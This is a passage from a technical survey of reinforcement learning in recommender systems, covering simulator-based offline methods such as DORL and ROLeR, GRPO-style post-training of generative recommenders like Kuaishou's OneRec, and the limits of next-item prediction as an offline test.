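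where r̂ is the simulator's prediction, u measures its uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. The method comes with a guarantee. If the penalties are large enough to cover the simulator's errors, the trained policy does at least as well with real users as any other policy would, less twice that other policy's penalties. It should therefore do nearly as well as the best policy that keeps to recommendations the simulator can predict reliably. But the log cannot confirm that the penalties are large enough for items it does not contain.

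In recommendation, the penalty also favours popular items, a problem that Gao and colleagues were among the few to examine. The simulator's predictions are most certain for these items because they have many logged responses. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.6 for a popular video, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 0.7 for a niche video, with an uncertainty of 0.2. At λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 0.55 and 0.5, so the recommender chooses the popular video. That video then collects more data, while the prediction for the niche video stays uncertain. This is called the Matthew effect, after a biblical verse about the rich getting richer.

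Some evidence suggests that repetition drives people away. Using a month of Kuaishou logs and a much longer set of music logs, Gao and colleagues measured repetition by dividing the number of items a person played in a day by the number of different categories or artists. Among people who played similar numbers of items, those with more repetitive days were generally less likely to return the next day. This correlation may not be causal, because people who are losing interest in an app may also explore less of it.

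### Rewarding variety in the log

Gao and colleagues' method, DORL, keeps the uncertainty penalty and adds a term based on how varied the old system's choices were:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ₁u(s, a) + λ₂[H(β(· | s)) − log N]

Here N is the number of items, and H is the entropy of the logging policy in state s, which is high when the old system showed many different items there. The bracket is zero if the old system chose evenly among all N items, and negative otherwise. With 7,583 items, it is about −8.2 in a state where the old system chose evenly between two items, and −2.0 where it chose evenly among 1,000. The working version rescales the entropy to lie between 0 and 1. To estimate the entropy, the method finds every place in the log where the same few items had just appeared, in any order, and counts which items came next.

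This term is the same for every item the policy might recommend in a given state. It affects the policy only through planning, by favouring items that lead to states where the log is more varied. DORL collects no new data, so this is a weaker form of exploration than showing unfamiliar items to real users.

The main test uses KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 Kuaishou users responded to nearly all of 3,327 videos, so the researchers can look up a real response to almost any recommendation. The reward is the time a user spent on the video divided by its length, so it exceeds 1 if they watched it more than once. The researchers added a rule that ends the session if a video repeats a category from the last four recommendations. Otherwise, the session ends after 30 recommendations. A second test uses KuaiRand, with clicks as the reward.

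An earlier system, CIRS (2022), used a similar quitting rule. It fits a causal model that separates a user's interest in a video from boredom with too many similar ones, and trains the policy on that model. In the tests in *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), CIRS learned to keep KuaiRec sessions going almost to the limit, as DORL did.

The table shows the average over 200 rounds of training, so a method's score depends on how fast it learns as well as how good its final policy is. The popular categories are those that together contain 80% of the items in the training data. ROLeR and DARLR are later methods that build on DORL. The ideal policy trains on the test rewards.

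| Method | KuaiRec: total reward | Reward per video | Videos per session | Share from popular categories | KuaiRand: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, without a simulator | 2.5 | 0.68 | 3.2 | 39% | 2.0 |
| Simulator with no penalty | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 36% | 10.9 |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 | 48% | 10.9 |
| DORL | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 38% | 11.9 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 1.23 | 27.0 | 44% | 13.5 |
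| DARLR | 35.2 | 1.26 | 27.4 | 49% | 13.8 |
| Ideal policy | 36.7 | 1.56 | 23.6 | 56% | 14.4 |

On KuaiRec, MOPO's penalty led people to watch more of each video, as intended. But the policy also moved towards popular categories, repeated itself sooner and earned a slightly lower total reward. DORL's sessions were more than twice as long as MOPO's, though its reward per video was lower. On KuaiRand, MOPO's penalty made almost no difference, and DORL's advantage was about the size of the variation between results.

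The ranking of the methods depends largely on the quitting rule. When Gao and colleagues shortened the rule's window so that users tolerated more repetition, other simulator-trained policies beat DORL. The rule also helps explain CQL's very poor score. A policy trained in a simulator can learn to prolong sessions by running thousands of them, whereas CQL must learn this from sparse logs. Its score is weak evidence of how it would perform on a platform where people do not leave as soon as a category repeats.

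DORL's entropy term brings back some of the risk that the uncertainty penalty was meant to remove. Where the old system spread its choices over many items, each item has fewer logged responses, so the simulator's predictions can be worse. On KuaiRec, the best setting for the entropy weight, λ₂, was 5, while the uncertainty weight, λ₁, was only 0.05. Differences in the entropy term could then outweigh the predicted reward for a whole video, which averaged less than 1. A policy trained with such a high λ₂ may choose items with doubtful predictions for the sake of variety, but a much lower λ₂ leads it back to popular items. Gao and colleagues searched for good settings using the test environments, which a platform cannot do before it launches a policy.

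### Correcting the simulator's rewards

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues traced DORL's remaining losses to inaccurate reward predictions. Their method, ROLeR, replaces the simulator's prediction for a user with the average reward from the most similar users. It measures uncertainty as the average distance to these neighbours and multiplies the reward by one minus that distance. If three neighbours' rewards for a video are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and their average distance is 0.2, the policy trains on a reward of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, plus DORL's entropy term.

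ROLeR's sessions on KuaiRec were hardly longer than DORL's, but the reward per video rose from 0.77 to 1.23. Better predictions thus brought a larger gain than DORL's changes to the penalties had. ROLeR also summarises the session with an attention network instead of a plain average, so the neighbours may not explain the whole gain.

ROLeR corrects the rewards once, before the policy starts training. *DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) keeps correcting them throughout training. At each recommendation, a second policy selects a group of reference users, and the system replaces the current reward estimate with the group's average. The second policy earns rewards for choosing people who resemble the user but differ from one another. The uncertainty penalty is the change in the estimate divided by the sum of the similarity and diversity scores. If an estimate jumps from 0.6 to 0.9 and the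 scores add up to 1.5, the penalty is 0.2. The penalty for the same jump is larger if the group is less representative.

DARLR's total on KuaiRec was 6% higher than ROLeR's, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Most of DARLR's performance depends on finding similar users. Removing the second policy's reward for similarity reduced the total from 35.2 to 15.8, while removing its reward for diversity reduced it only to 34.2.

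The quitting rule hardly mattered on two further datasets, which contain ratings of coats and songs, because every method reached the limit of 30 recommendations. A simple bandit earned 73.7 on coats and 66.8 on songs, slightly more than DORL's 71.4 and 66.4. ROLeR and DARLR beat the bandit by correcting the rewards. These results agree with the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues that planning ahead adds little on rating datasets.

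### When the simulator shares the log's bias

A simulator that learns from a biased log reproduces the bias, and training a policy on it for longer does not remove it. In the earlier example, the documentary went mostly to television users, who finish more of everything, and the log did not record the device. Half the users are on phones, so 40% of people would finish the documentary and 55% would finish the comedy clip. A simulator fitted to the log predicts 56% for the documentary and 43% for the clip, so a policy trained on it learns to show everyone the documentary.

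Suppose the engineers then test the policy in a second simulator, fitted to different days of the same log. It also predicts 56% and 43%, so the test appears to confirm that the policy improves on showing the clip by 13 percentage points. In reality, the share of videos that users finish would be 15 points lower than if they were shown the clip. Averaging several simulators or penalising differences between their predictions would not reveal the error either, because they would all make the same wrong prediction with high confidence.

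Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, try to make simulated sessions more realistic. They train a model, called a discriminator, to estimate whether a session is real or simulated, and reduce the rewards from sessions that look simulated. This can catch implausible behaviour, such as a user who clicks on everything. But the real sessions all come from the old system, so the discriminator cannot distinguish unrealistic sessions from those that are unfamiliar because the recommendations were different. In the documentary example, sessions with the wrong completion rates would pass the discriminator because they match the log.

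KuaiRec avoids much of this problem by testing policies on real responses to nearly every video. The other three datasets have too few responses for that. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues explain in *ROLeR* that a model called DeepFM predicts the test rewards for these datasets, and that the training simulator is also a DeepFM model. The test model learns mainly from items shown to users at random, which removes some exposure bias, but both models can still make the same kinds of error. DARLR's total on KuaiRand is 96% of the ideal policy's, but the "ideal" policy is the one that does best on DeepFM's predicted rewards.

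Even KuaiRec contains real responses only to individual videos. In the simulations built on it, simulated users' tastes stay fixed throughout a session, and they leave according to a rule the researchers wrote. None of the results for FeedRec, DORL, ROLeR or DARLR comes from a live test, so the evidence that training on a simulator would help real users remains weak.

### Treating the offline policy as a starting point

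Conservative methods assume that the offline policy is final, so they treat every unfamiliar item as a risk. Ni, Jain and colleagues questioned that assumption in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They argue that if a policy will keep learning after launch, offline training should also prepare it to improve. A policy that gives unfamiliar actions almost no probability may never gather evidence that some of them are good. They cite research on language models in which later reinforcement learning mostly changed how often a model used behaviours it already had, and rarely produced new ones.

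They propose a policy that keeps a record of what has happened since launch, sometimes tries uncertain actions, and switches to others when these fail. One way to train it is to build several models of the world that all fit the log but differ in what the log doesn't cover. The policy is trained on all of them without being told which one it is in, so it learns when an uncertain action is worth trying.

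MOPO penalises actions on which its models' predictions differ, but such actions can be worth trying because the user's response helps show which prediction is right. Suppose the old system never showed opera to teenagers. Half of the plausible models predict that a given teenager would finish 80% of opera clips, and the other half predict 10%. The teenager finishes 50% of familiar clips. The average prediction for opera is 45%, so the best fixed policy never shows it, even with no penalty for uncertainty. If one opera clip would reveal which prediction is right, a policy that tries opera first and then shows whichever type is better can expect 0.45 + 9 × 0.65 = 6.3 finished clips out of ten, compared with 5 for the fixed policy. The gain would be smaller with a real user, whose response to one clip would be less conclusive.

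Supporters of conservatism object that overestimation returns as soon as the constraints are relaxed, and that some mistakes are too serious to make even once. Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary and list overestimation as an unsolved problem, but they cite recent work in which planning over longer simulated sequences reduced it. Another objection is that offline training should only provide a stable start and leave exploration to the live system. Ni and colleagues reply that this works when live experience is plentiful, but that when it is limited, a policy with a narrow start can waste it.

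Their paper concerns reinforcement learning in general and reports no experiments on recommenders. The argument fits recommendation well in some respects, since platforms constantly collect new responses and most policies already take a user's recent history into account. But exploration has drawbacks, so an adaptive policy would still need limits on what it may try.

Current benchmarks cannot answer this question because they rarely measure how much a policy improves after training. Ni and colleagues propose scoring policies over several consecutive episodes and carrying memory from one to the next. The KuaiRec test scores each session separately, so a policy that uses one session to learn what a user likes gets no credit for recommending it in the next.

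## Reinforcement learning in generative recommenders

Generative recommenders generate an item's identifier token by token. They first learn from logs and then train on their own suggestions, which a reward model usually scores in place of real users. They can then exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as a policy trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's mistakes.

### Spelling out an item

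A platform with billions of videos describes each one with a semantic identifier, a short sequence of codes from a fixed set, because it cannot give every video its own token. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou's OneRec first turns a video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text and images into lists of numbers, adjusted so that videos with similar audiences get similar lists. It then assigns three codes, with the second and third each describing what the earlier codes left out.

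Suppose a single number, 67, describes a video. The first set of codes stands for 20, 60 and 100, and the closest is 60, which leaves 7. The second set stands for −10, 0 and 10, and the closest is 10, which leaves −3 for the third code. The codes run from coarse to fine, and similar videos tend to share their first codes. With 8,192 codes at each level, three levels allow about 550 billion combinations.

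The probability of recommending an item is the product of the probabilities of its codes. If the model gives the first code 20%, the second 10% and the third 50%, the item's probability is 1%. To find probable items without scoring the whole catalogue, the system uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial identifiers after each code and extends those. Most combinations of codes don't match any item, so many systems use constrained decoding. They store all valid identifiers in a tree and give zero probability to any code that would lead outside it.

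Shared codes let the model apply what it has learned about old videos to similar new ones. *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that these codes made the approach practical but have become its bottleneck, because designers have treated them mainly as a way to compress a catalogue. Beam search creates another difficulty, because it drops an item whose first code is improbable before any later stage can estimate the item's value.

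### From imitation to reward

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next item, one code at a time. OneRec's main model learned from about 100 billion logged examples. Its developers acknowledge that a model trained this way only reproduces the choices of the older recommender that produced the log, so they add reinforcement learning to overcome that limit.

In this second stage, called post-training, the model generates a group of candidates for one user, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed for mathematical reasoning. For a group of G candidates with rewards r₁ to r_G, candidate i has the advantage

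Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model generates four videos. Their mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29.

| Video | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.37 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

Training raises the probabilities of the codes in videos 1 and 2, lowers those in videos 3 and 4, and caps the importance ratios. The group's mean is the baseline, so the method needs no critic.

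Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise. Rewards of 0.54, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.46 would give exactly the same advantages as those in the table, even if the reward model can't reliably detect such small differences. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common when the only reward is for generating the item the user chose next. *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation* (Ding, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that 80–90% of samples early in training contained no correct item. Its method still uses these failures, by training the model to prefer the user's actual choice to each wrong guess.

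### How Kuaishou rewards OneRec

OneRec's main reward is the P-Score, a neural network's estimate of how much a particular user would like a video. The network predicts separate responses, such as long views and likes, and learns to combine them into one number. Engineers still choose how heavily each response counts in the network's training. They can also adjust the reward for other purposes, such as limiting videos from content farms, which mostly repackage other people's clips. When these videos exceeded a target share, the team scaled down the rewards for them, which cut their views by 9.59% while watch time stayed stable.

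The one-week live test mentioned earlier ran on 5% of traffic in the main Kuaishou app and Kuaishou Lite. One version showed OneRec's top choices, while in the other the reward model selected from OneRec's candidates. The table shows changes relative to the older multi-stage system.

| Measure | Kuaishou, OneRec alone | Kuaishou, with selection | Lite, OneRec alone | Lite, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
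| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

Without the reward model's selection, OneRec matched the older system on time spent but received fewer likes, follows and comments. Adding that selection produced the clear gains. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, point out that the generator in this version is a retrieval stage again, although OneRec was meant to replace the separate stages.

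Other tests compared OneRec with and without reinforcement learning. With the P-Score as the reward, reinforcement learning raised time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Lite. When the team rewarded only the predicted chance of a view, the gain fell from 0.49% with 32 candidates to 0.38% with 128 and 0.09% with 512, the number OneRec uses in production. Reinforcement learning seems to move good videos towards the top of the list, which matters less when the system searches a long list.

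Selection at the end cannot recover videos that beam search has already dropped. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, therefore apply a reward model at every step of the search. Each code's score is

log P + R/β

where P is the generator's probability for the code, R is the predicted value of choosing it and β controls how closely the search follows the generator. At β = 1, a code with a probability of 10% and a value of 1.5 scores −0.8, which beats a code with a probability of 30% and a value of 0, at −1.2. Kuaishou uses the method because it can change the balance between goals such as clicks and gifts without retraining the generator. The search is still only as good as the reward model's predictions.

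### Learning from what people watched

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor to OneRec that takes its reward from users' real viewing. OneRec's reward model needed so much computing power that the team could generate training samples for only 1% of users, and the policy could exploit the reward model's errors.

OneRec-V2 scores a video by comparing how long a user watched it with how long they watched past videos of similar length. If someone watches 40 seconds of a one-minute video, and watched 40 seconds or less of 17 out of 20 past videos of similar length, the score is 0.85. This keeps long videos from scoring higher just because they last longer. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1, videos that users marked as disliked get −1, and the system ignores the rest.

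Some of these videos came from the older pipeline, which has no usable record of its probabilities. The team sets their importance ratio to 1, so nothing corrects for how the older pipeline chose them. In a live test of a smaller model that learned only from the older pipeline's videos, time in the main app rose by 0.165% over the original OneRec, but the number of videos viewed fell by 0.9%. When the data included OneRec's own recommendations, time rose by 0.227% and views rose by 0.7%.

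The choice of reward also affected how much each behaviour improved. In another test in the main app, training on viewing time raised time in the app by 0.299% and comments by 0.9%. Training on the reward model raised time in the app by 0.269% and comments by 15.5%.

The full OneRec-V2 used only the viewing-time reward. In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, it raised time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite compared with the original OneRec. OneRec-V2 also had a new network design and used a longer user history, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gain.

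A separate test on 1% of traffic turned caching off so that OneRec-V2 handled every request. Time in the app rose by 0.405% on Kuaishou and 0.958% on Lite, and likes rose by 15.0% and 12.8%. But views of new videos fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. The report calls this a critical challenge and gives no cause. The reward may contribute, because a video can earn it only after people have seen it, whereas a reward model can score any video the system generates. The test can't confirm this, since the network changed too. With fewer views of new videos, the next model will have less evidence about them.

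One remedy is to reserve space for new videos. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a system at Kwai Brazil with separate generators for watch time, shares and new videos, each with a quota of candidates. In a seven-day test against the original OneRec, a measure of new videos' exposure rose by 2.09% and time per device by 0.37%. New videos can therefore gain a little exposure without reducing viewing time, but the test does not show that quotas would reverse a fall as large as OneRec-V2's.

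### Why penalties make training unstable

When GRPO penalises a candidate, most of the probability it loses moves to outputs that were already likely. In OneRec, this made some valid codes as improbable as invalid ones, and fewer than half of the generated identifiers then matched a real video. After the team added a format reward, which reinforces a random selection of valid identifiers, the valid share rose to 95% and time in the app rose by 0.13%.

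Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) identify three problems with GRPO in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*. GRPO's cap discards a sample once its importance ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, which wastes data. The cap does not apply when the ratio of a penalised code rises, so a few penalties can dominate training. The update also depends on how much a code's probability has changed, not on its current probability, so training can keep making large updates to the probability of a code that the model would almost never choose.

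The strength of the push on a code's score is |A| × (π/π_old) × (1 − π), where π is the code's current probability and π_old its probability when the model generated the sample. If a code with an advantage of −1 has gone from 1% to 5%, the push is 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), which Kuaishou first used in OneRec-V2, replaces π_old with

max(π_old, π) if the advantage is positive or zero

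max(π_old, 1 − π) if the advantage is negative

and treats this number as a constant when it computes the gradient. In the example, the denominator becomes 0.95 and the push falls to 0.05. The push can never exceed |A|(1 − π) for a rewarded code or |A|π for a penalised one, so penalties fade as a code becomes unlikely. This also helps when the ratio is 1, as it is for OneRec-V2's data from the older pipeline. For a penalised code with a probability of 0.1%, the push falls from 0.999 to 0.001. (The main experiments apply the same idea to whole identifiers, with a looser limit on penalties.)

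Zheng and colleagues tested GBPO offline on shopping and video-game reviews, using a fixed ranking model to provide rewards. They counted a run as collapsed if the share of cases with the correct item in the top ten fell more than two percentage points below its earlier best. On the game data, all 15 runs of five rival methods collapsed, but none of GBPO's three did. Accuracy was still similar, averaging 9.08% for the best rival and 9.01% for GBPO, because the researchers scored each collapsed run at its best point before the collapse. They also used a high learning rate for the accuracy comparisons, which makes collapse more likely.

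Another comparison raises doubts about whether reinforcement learning was necessary. The researchers used ordinary supervised learning to train the same generator to imitate the ranking model's preferences among candidates. This method and GBPO each scored higher on six of the twelve accuracy measures on the shopping data, and neither collapsed. GBPO makes reinforcement learning safer to run, but it can't correct a wrong reward.

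### Losing good candidates further down the list

Penalties can also do harm without making training collapse. Chen and colleagues ranked every product in five shopping datasets before and after GRPO training. On office products, the customer's next item appeared in the top five 0.7 percentage points more often after training, but the share of cases where it appeared in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. All five datasets showed some loss further down the list. Tests limited to the top ten miss this loss, which matters because many platforms pass hundreds of generated candidates to a ranking model.

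The researchers trace the loss to the log, which contains only one next item per customer, so training penalises every other candidate as wrong. Printer ink may be a sensible suggestion for thousands of people but is rarely the next thing any of them buys. The accumulated penalties push ink off the list even for customers who were about to buy it. When the researchers removed all penalties, both the loss and the gain at the top disappeared. When they used penalties alone, the loss at least tripled.

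Their remedy adds a term to the loss that preserves the original order of items outside the sampled group. On office products, it recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost from the top 500 and kept the gain at the top. A reward model that scored ink as a good suggestion would also reduce the problem, provided it could accurately score items the user had never seen.

### When the reward model is wrong

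Logs contain little data on items that the old system rarely showed, so a reward model trained on them may overestimate some of these items. The generator can produce such items, and training favours the overestimated ones. OneRec's developers saw signs of this when they compared two sources of training samples. Training on samples from the current policy led to rewards 5.6% higher than training on samples from the pretrained model, but the live gains in time spent in the app were nearly the same, at 1.56% and 1.51%. They attribute this mismatch to slight reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the reward.

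Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, found stronger evidence at JD.com. With plain GRPO, the reward model's average click score for the top ten products rose from 0.198 to 0.216. However, the customer's next item appeared in the top ten in only 10.4% of cases, down from 11.0%, and invalid identifiers rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. The drop in matches is ambiguous, because a better recommender might depart from the log, but invalid identifiers are clearly failures. When the team used more training data, the policy exploited the reward model so heavily that they returned to a single week of logs.

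Across all cases, re-sorting 50 generated candidates by reward moved the customer's actual choice up by only 0.5 places on average, and re-sorting 128 candidates moved it down by 0.3. The reward model helped more when the generator had ranked the choice outside the top third of 50. In those cases it moved the choice up by 11.4 places, from about 30th to 19th. A random shuffle would have moved it to about 25th, so only part of that gain comes from the reward model.

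AdaGRPO always trains on next-item prediction and adds the GRPO loss only for examples that meet two conditions. The generator must rank the customer's actual choice outside its top third. The reward model must rank that choice in its top third and place five products generated for other customers near the bottom. The second condition tests whether the reward model can tell which products are relevant to the customer.

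At the end of training, AdaGRPO put the next item in the top ten 11.6% of the time, and 0.27% of identifiers were invalid. With GRPO added to every example, the figures were 11.1% and 0.59%. The size of AdaGRPO's advantage is uncertain, because a breakdown of the same test into five equal groups implies a difference of only about 0.05 points. In an eight-day live test, AdaGRPO raised effective product-page views by 0.43% and the click rate by 0.27%, both statistically significant. An earlier live test of GRPO on every example found no significant gain in either, but it ran on different dates against a different control.

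AdaGRPO can check the reward model only where the log contains the customer's actual choice, so it can't verify the model's scores for products that the old system never showed.

### Doing without the reward model

*OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another JD.com system, which drops the reward model. During pretraining, the system receives an instruction stating whether the customer in the log clicked on the product, put it in the cart or ordered it. Once deployed, it receives the instruction for whichever behaviour the shop wants on that page. The instruction changes which products the system generates, whereas a reward model applied to a finished list can only reorder it.

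In post-training, the reward is the weighted share of generated codes that match the logged ones, with more weight on earlier codes. If the weights for one product were 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, matching only the first two codes would give a reward of 0.86, so a product from the right broad category can still receive part of the reward. The model also learns from a teacher, a copy of itself that receives the customer's later clicks and purchases as an extra input. This information makes the teacher's predictions more confident, and training moves the ordinary model's predictions towards them at selected steps.

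This removes the errors of a separate reward model, but both signals still come from logs. A good product that the old system never showed receives no reward unless its codes resemble those of a logged product.

In offline tests, the full system's top 512 candidates included the customer's choice 44.1% of the time, compared with 43.1% for a system trained with a reward model. The reward-model system lacked the behaviour instruction, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward alone. A fairer comparison is with continued supervised training of the first system, which reached 43.7%. Adding the code-matching reward left this figure unchanged, and the teacher accounted for the rise to 44.1%.

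Live tests ran in six parts of the shop, on 5–20% of traffic for five to eight days. The first five tested the changes to pretraining, and conversion rose by 1.6–4.4%. Only the sixth tested post-training. Sales value rose by 4.25% in that test, which was barely significant (p = 0.048), and conversion rose by 0.56%, which was not significant. The evidence for the new reward is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the behaviour instruction.

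### Do these systems optimise the long run?

Critics can object that most of this is one-step ranking. The user does nothing between the three generated codes, the episode ends when the identifier is complete, and the reward covers only that item. In MDP terms, OneRec is a contextual bandit with a very large set of actions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* largely accepts this point. It says that its reward relies on rules connecting short-term viewing with long-term value, and it leaves directly optimising long-term value to future work.

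In OxygenREC-v2, later purchases help the teacher predict what a customer wants, but those purchases happened under the old recommender. A recommendation still earns no credit for causing a purchase that would not otherwise have happened.

A one-step reward can still improve retention if it favours videos that bring people back. OneRec-V2 raised Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure by 0.069% in the main app and 0.034% on Lite, both above the company's threshold for significance. The benefit is real but is not evidence of planning, and a week is too short to show whether it lasts.

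It would be easy to add future rewards to the GRPO formula by replacing each reward rᵢ with rᵢ + γV(sᵢ′), where V(sᵢ′) is the value of the user's state after candidate i. Suppose the discounted future values of the four videos in the earlier example are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. The totals are then 1.1, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.4, so video 2 overtakes video 1, with an advantage of 1.31 against 0.53. But V is hard to estimate because most generated candidates are never shown to a user, so their effects are never observed. The system would need a critic or a simulator, which would introduce errors that GRPO's simple one-step rewards avoid.

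Rewarding early signs that a user will return is more practical. SaFRO, the 2026 Kuaishou search system, uses group-relative training with a reward that includes whether the user searches again the next day, though its policy sets ranking weights instead of generating items. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues use later saves and downloads as training signals for ranking models. A generative recommender could use either kind of signal as its reward. It would then favour items that tend to precede a return, but it still would not plan a sequence of recommendations.

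## How offline tests can mislead

Only platforms can test recommenders on live users, and even they cannot test every idea that way, so researchers first judge most new methods on logs. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (2019) warns that traditional offline results often correlate poorly with live performance. Reinforcement learning has an additional problem, because the most common offline test does not measure the cumulative engagement that these methods try to maximise.

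### Next-item prediction as a test

The most common offline test is next-item prediction, which counts how often a model's top-ranked items include the one the user chose next. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, searched nine major conferences from 2017 to 2022 and found 39 papers that applied reinforcement learning to sequential recommendation. Of the 24 with an offline test, 22 used next-item prediction. The other 15 papers used only live platforms or simulators.

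Deffayet and colleagues object to the test for three reasons. The first is its short horizon, since the logged session continues in the same way whatever the model recommends. Suppose a policy suggests an unfamiliar comedian to learn about a user's sense of humour. The test counts the comedian as a miss, and the policy can't use what it would have learned to make better suggestions later.

Lee and colleagues pointed out that public datasets lack delayed responses, such as a customer's value over many years. Deffayet and colleagues argue that adding these responses would not be enough. A record that a customer was still happy with a camera after three years does not show whether the whole series of recommendations was varied enough to keep that customer interested.

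They also object that exposure bias makes the logged item a poor target. A model that recommends something better than the logged item is marked wrong, so the surest way to score well is to reproduce the logged choices. The film-rating experiments by Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting a choice and recommending a good item. SASRec, which they trained to predict the next film a person would rate, earned lower simulated ratings on all four datasets than a model that recommended popular films. On one of the MovieLens datasets, SASRec averaged 3.88 stars and the popularity model averaged 4.35.

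The third objection concerns safety, because next-item prediction can completely hide the overestimation errors that Q-learning is prone to. Suppose a model greatly overestimates the value of one terrible video and ranks it first for everybody, with the video each user actually chose next in second place. The chosen video is always in the top 20, so the model gets a perfect score, but a platform that shows only the top item would give every user the terrible video.

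### A good policy with a bad score

*On the Unexpected Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (Labarca, Parra and Toro Icarte, 2024) proves that the best long-run policy can score arbitrarily worse on next-item prediction than a supervised model. The proof uses a log with only two items. In n sessions, the user chooses item 2 and leaves. In one other session, the user chooses item 1 and then item 2. Each choice earns a reward of 1.

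The supervised model learns to predict item 2 at the start, because most sessions begin with it, and to predict item 2 again after item 1. It is wrong only about the start of the longer session, so it gets n + 1 of the n + 2 predictions right. The long-run policy starts with item 1, because the session that began with item 1 earned 1 + γ and the others earned only 1. It gets both predictions right in the longer session and none in the others. With n = 98, the supervised model scores 99% and the policy scores 2%. The ratio of the scores is (n + 1)/2, which grows without limit. (The paper prints the ratio as n + ½, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

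The policy in this proof is optimal only if every user would accept item 1 and then go on to item 2, as one user did. If the other 98 users would have ignored item 1, the policy's low score is correct. The test cannot distinguish these cases, because the log does not record how those 98 users would have responded to item 1.

A second theorem shows that if a supervised model is flexible enough to fit a set of sessions perfectly, no policy, including a long-run one, can beat it at next-item prediction on those sessions. The supervised model ranks items by how often they came next, and no other ranking scores higher. Reinforcement learning can therefore beat such a model on this test only on new sessions, by improving generalisation.

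### Replacing Q-learning with a count

Published results nevertheless showed that reinforcement learning improved next-item prediction. Labarca and colleagues investigated why, using SQN, which trains a Q-learning head beside a next-item predictor. SQN rewards a click with 1 and a purchase with 5, and uses a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The correct values for logged choices therefore lie between 1 and 10 and depend mostly on the next two or three events. For example, a value of 7.5 could mean two purchases followed by the end of the session. Learning these values might help the network simply by teaching it what kind of event comes next.

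The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the Q-learning head with simpler tasks. For RetailRocket cart additions, which the study treats as purchases, a recurrent network based on GRU4Rec ranked the customer's next item in its top 20 in 23.1% of cases (the hit rate at 20). Adding Q-learning raised the hit rate to 27.0%. Predicting the types of the next two events raised it only to 23.8%, so the explanation accounts for little of the gain.

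The researchers then checked which features of a session best explained the Q-values that SQN had learned. The most informative was the number of items the user had already interacted with. The actual discounted return, which the Q-values are supposed to estimate, ranked last of the five features in their final analysis. When the researchers replaced Q-learning with predicting the number of past interactions, the hit rate reached 27.5%.

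The table shows the same comparison for four sequence models. The method in the SARSA column estimates the value of the logged choices without looking for better ones.

| Sequence model | Next-item prediction only | With Q-learning | With SARSA | With the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 23.1% | 27.0% | 27.2% | 27.5% |
| Caser | 22.2% | 27.2% | 26.4% | 33.0% |
| NextItNet | 32.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 41.1% |
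| SASRec | 35.1% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 38.5% |

The count matched or beat Q-learning with two of the networks. It produced about three quarters of the gain with NextItNet and about half with SASRec, so it only partly explains the gain. Switching from Q-learning to SARSA changed the hit rate by less than one percentage point with every network, so the search for a better policy contributed almost nothing to these scores. Future rewards may still have helped training, because SARSA includes them too.

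### Stronger baselines

In *Reassessing the Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems for Sequential Recommendation*, Rajapakse and Jannach asked whether the models that SQN improved were good to begin with. They reproduced the earlier gains with the original code and data. But that code used simplified versions of GRU4Rec and SASRec, as Rajapakse (2026) explains in *Recommender Systems*. The GRU4Rec version, for example, lacked some of the original's training techniques.

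The researchers added the official version of GRU4Rec and two nearest-neighbour methods, which find past sessions similar to the current one and recommend the items in them. They tuned every model on each dataset by trying 100 random combinations of settings. They also made new data splits, reserving the latest sessions for testing. In the files that Labarca and colleagues had shared, the supposedly time-ordered test set contained the same sessions as an earlier random one. A random split lets a model train on sessions that took place after the ones it has to predict.

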